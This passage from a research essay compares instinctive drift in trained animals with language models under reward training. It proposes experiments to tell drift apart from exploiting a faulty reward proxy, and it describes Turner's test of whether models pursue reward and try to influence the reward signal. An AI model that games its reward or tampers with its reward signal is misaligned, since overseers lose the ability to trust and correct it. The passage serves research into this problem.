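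where ω is the weight of the built-in push and p is the share of trials on which the bird withholds its peck. When ω is above 2/3, the bird settles where the part in square brackets is negative, so a larger reward leads to more pecking.

The penalty that keeps a language model close to its pretrained policy has the opposite effect. It doesn't grow with the reward, so a larger reward outweighs it. The table uses the same settings as the earlier calculations, with μ = 5 for the pigeons and, for the language model, a right answer that starts out 1,000 times rarer than the wrong one.

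| Learner | Rewarded response, reward of 1 | Reward of 2 | Reward of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pigeon, weak push (ω = 0.2) | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Simulated pigeon, strong push (ω = 0.8) | 38% | 34% | 30% |
| Language model with a penalty (β = 0.2) | 13% | 96% | Over 99% |

If a larger reward made a language model's old habit more common, that would be good evidence for something like the pigeon's push. Standard GRPO can't be used for this test, because it divides by the spread of the rewards and so cancels any change in their size. Without that division, larger rewards produce larger updates, which can make training collapse for unrelated reasons. Training on a second task with no competing habit would show whether that had happened. The pigs only weakly support the prediction that a larger reward strengthens the old habit, because the Brelands increased their hunger rather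 than their reward, and hunger made no difference to the rats that carried ball bearings.

Another test is whether researchers can predict the intruding behavior from the learner before reward training begins, as they could have done for the pigs and the raccoon. For language models, they could sample several pretrained models on the task, record each one's most common competing habit, and then train them all with the same reward. If the cause is drift, each model should lapse into its own habit and lose reward. If the cause is a faulty proxy, models able to find the same exploit should converge on it and gain reward. If the habit is accidental, reward should stay roughly the same, and the habit may differ between runs of the same model, though it could also recur if it was common to begin with.

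Schulz showed that this general kind of forecast is possible. Before the new task began, Schulz used each copy's weights to predict how much faster the copy with control would learn. Across four versions of the task, the predicted differences ranged from 3.1 to 5.4 points and the measured differences from 3.3 to 5.4. The predicted advantage almost disappeared when the calculation included differences in the copies' starting answers but ignored differences in how an update would change those answers. A researcher looking for drift might therefore need to examine how a model responds to training as well as what it does beforehand. But Schulz predicted the speed of learning in a simple game, which is much easier than predicting which habit will intrude on a complicated task.

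Turner proposed a test of whether models pursue reward. To count as a reward optimizer, a model that could either get reward without completing the task or complete the task without reward would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, across many kinds of task. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, and to have learned this from ordinary reward training without instructions or examples. A model that pursued reward without trying to influence the signal would therefore not count, so a negative result would not refute Christiano's objection.

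If a model did pass, Turner would want to know whether a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI would also pass. If the second model failed, the first model's tendency to pursue reward would itself have come from its prior repertoire.
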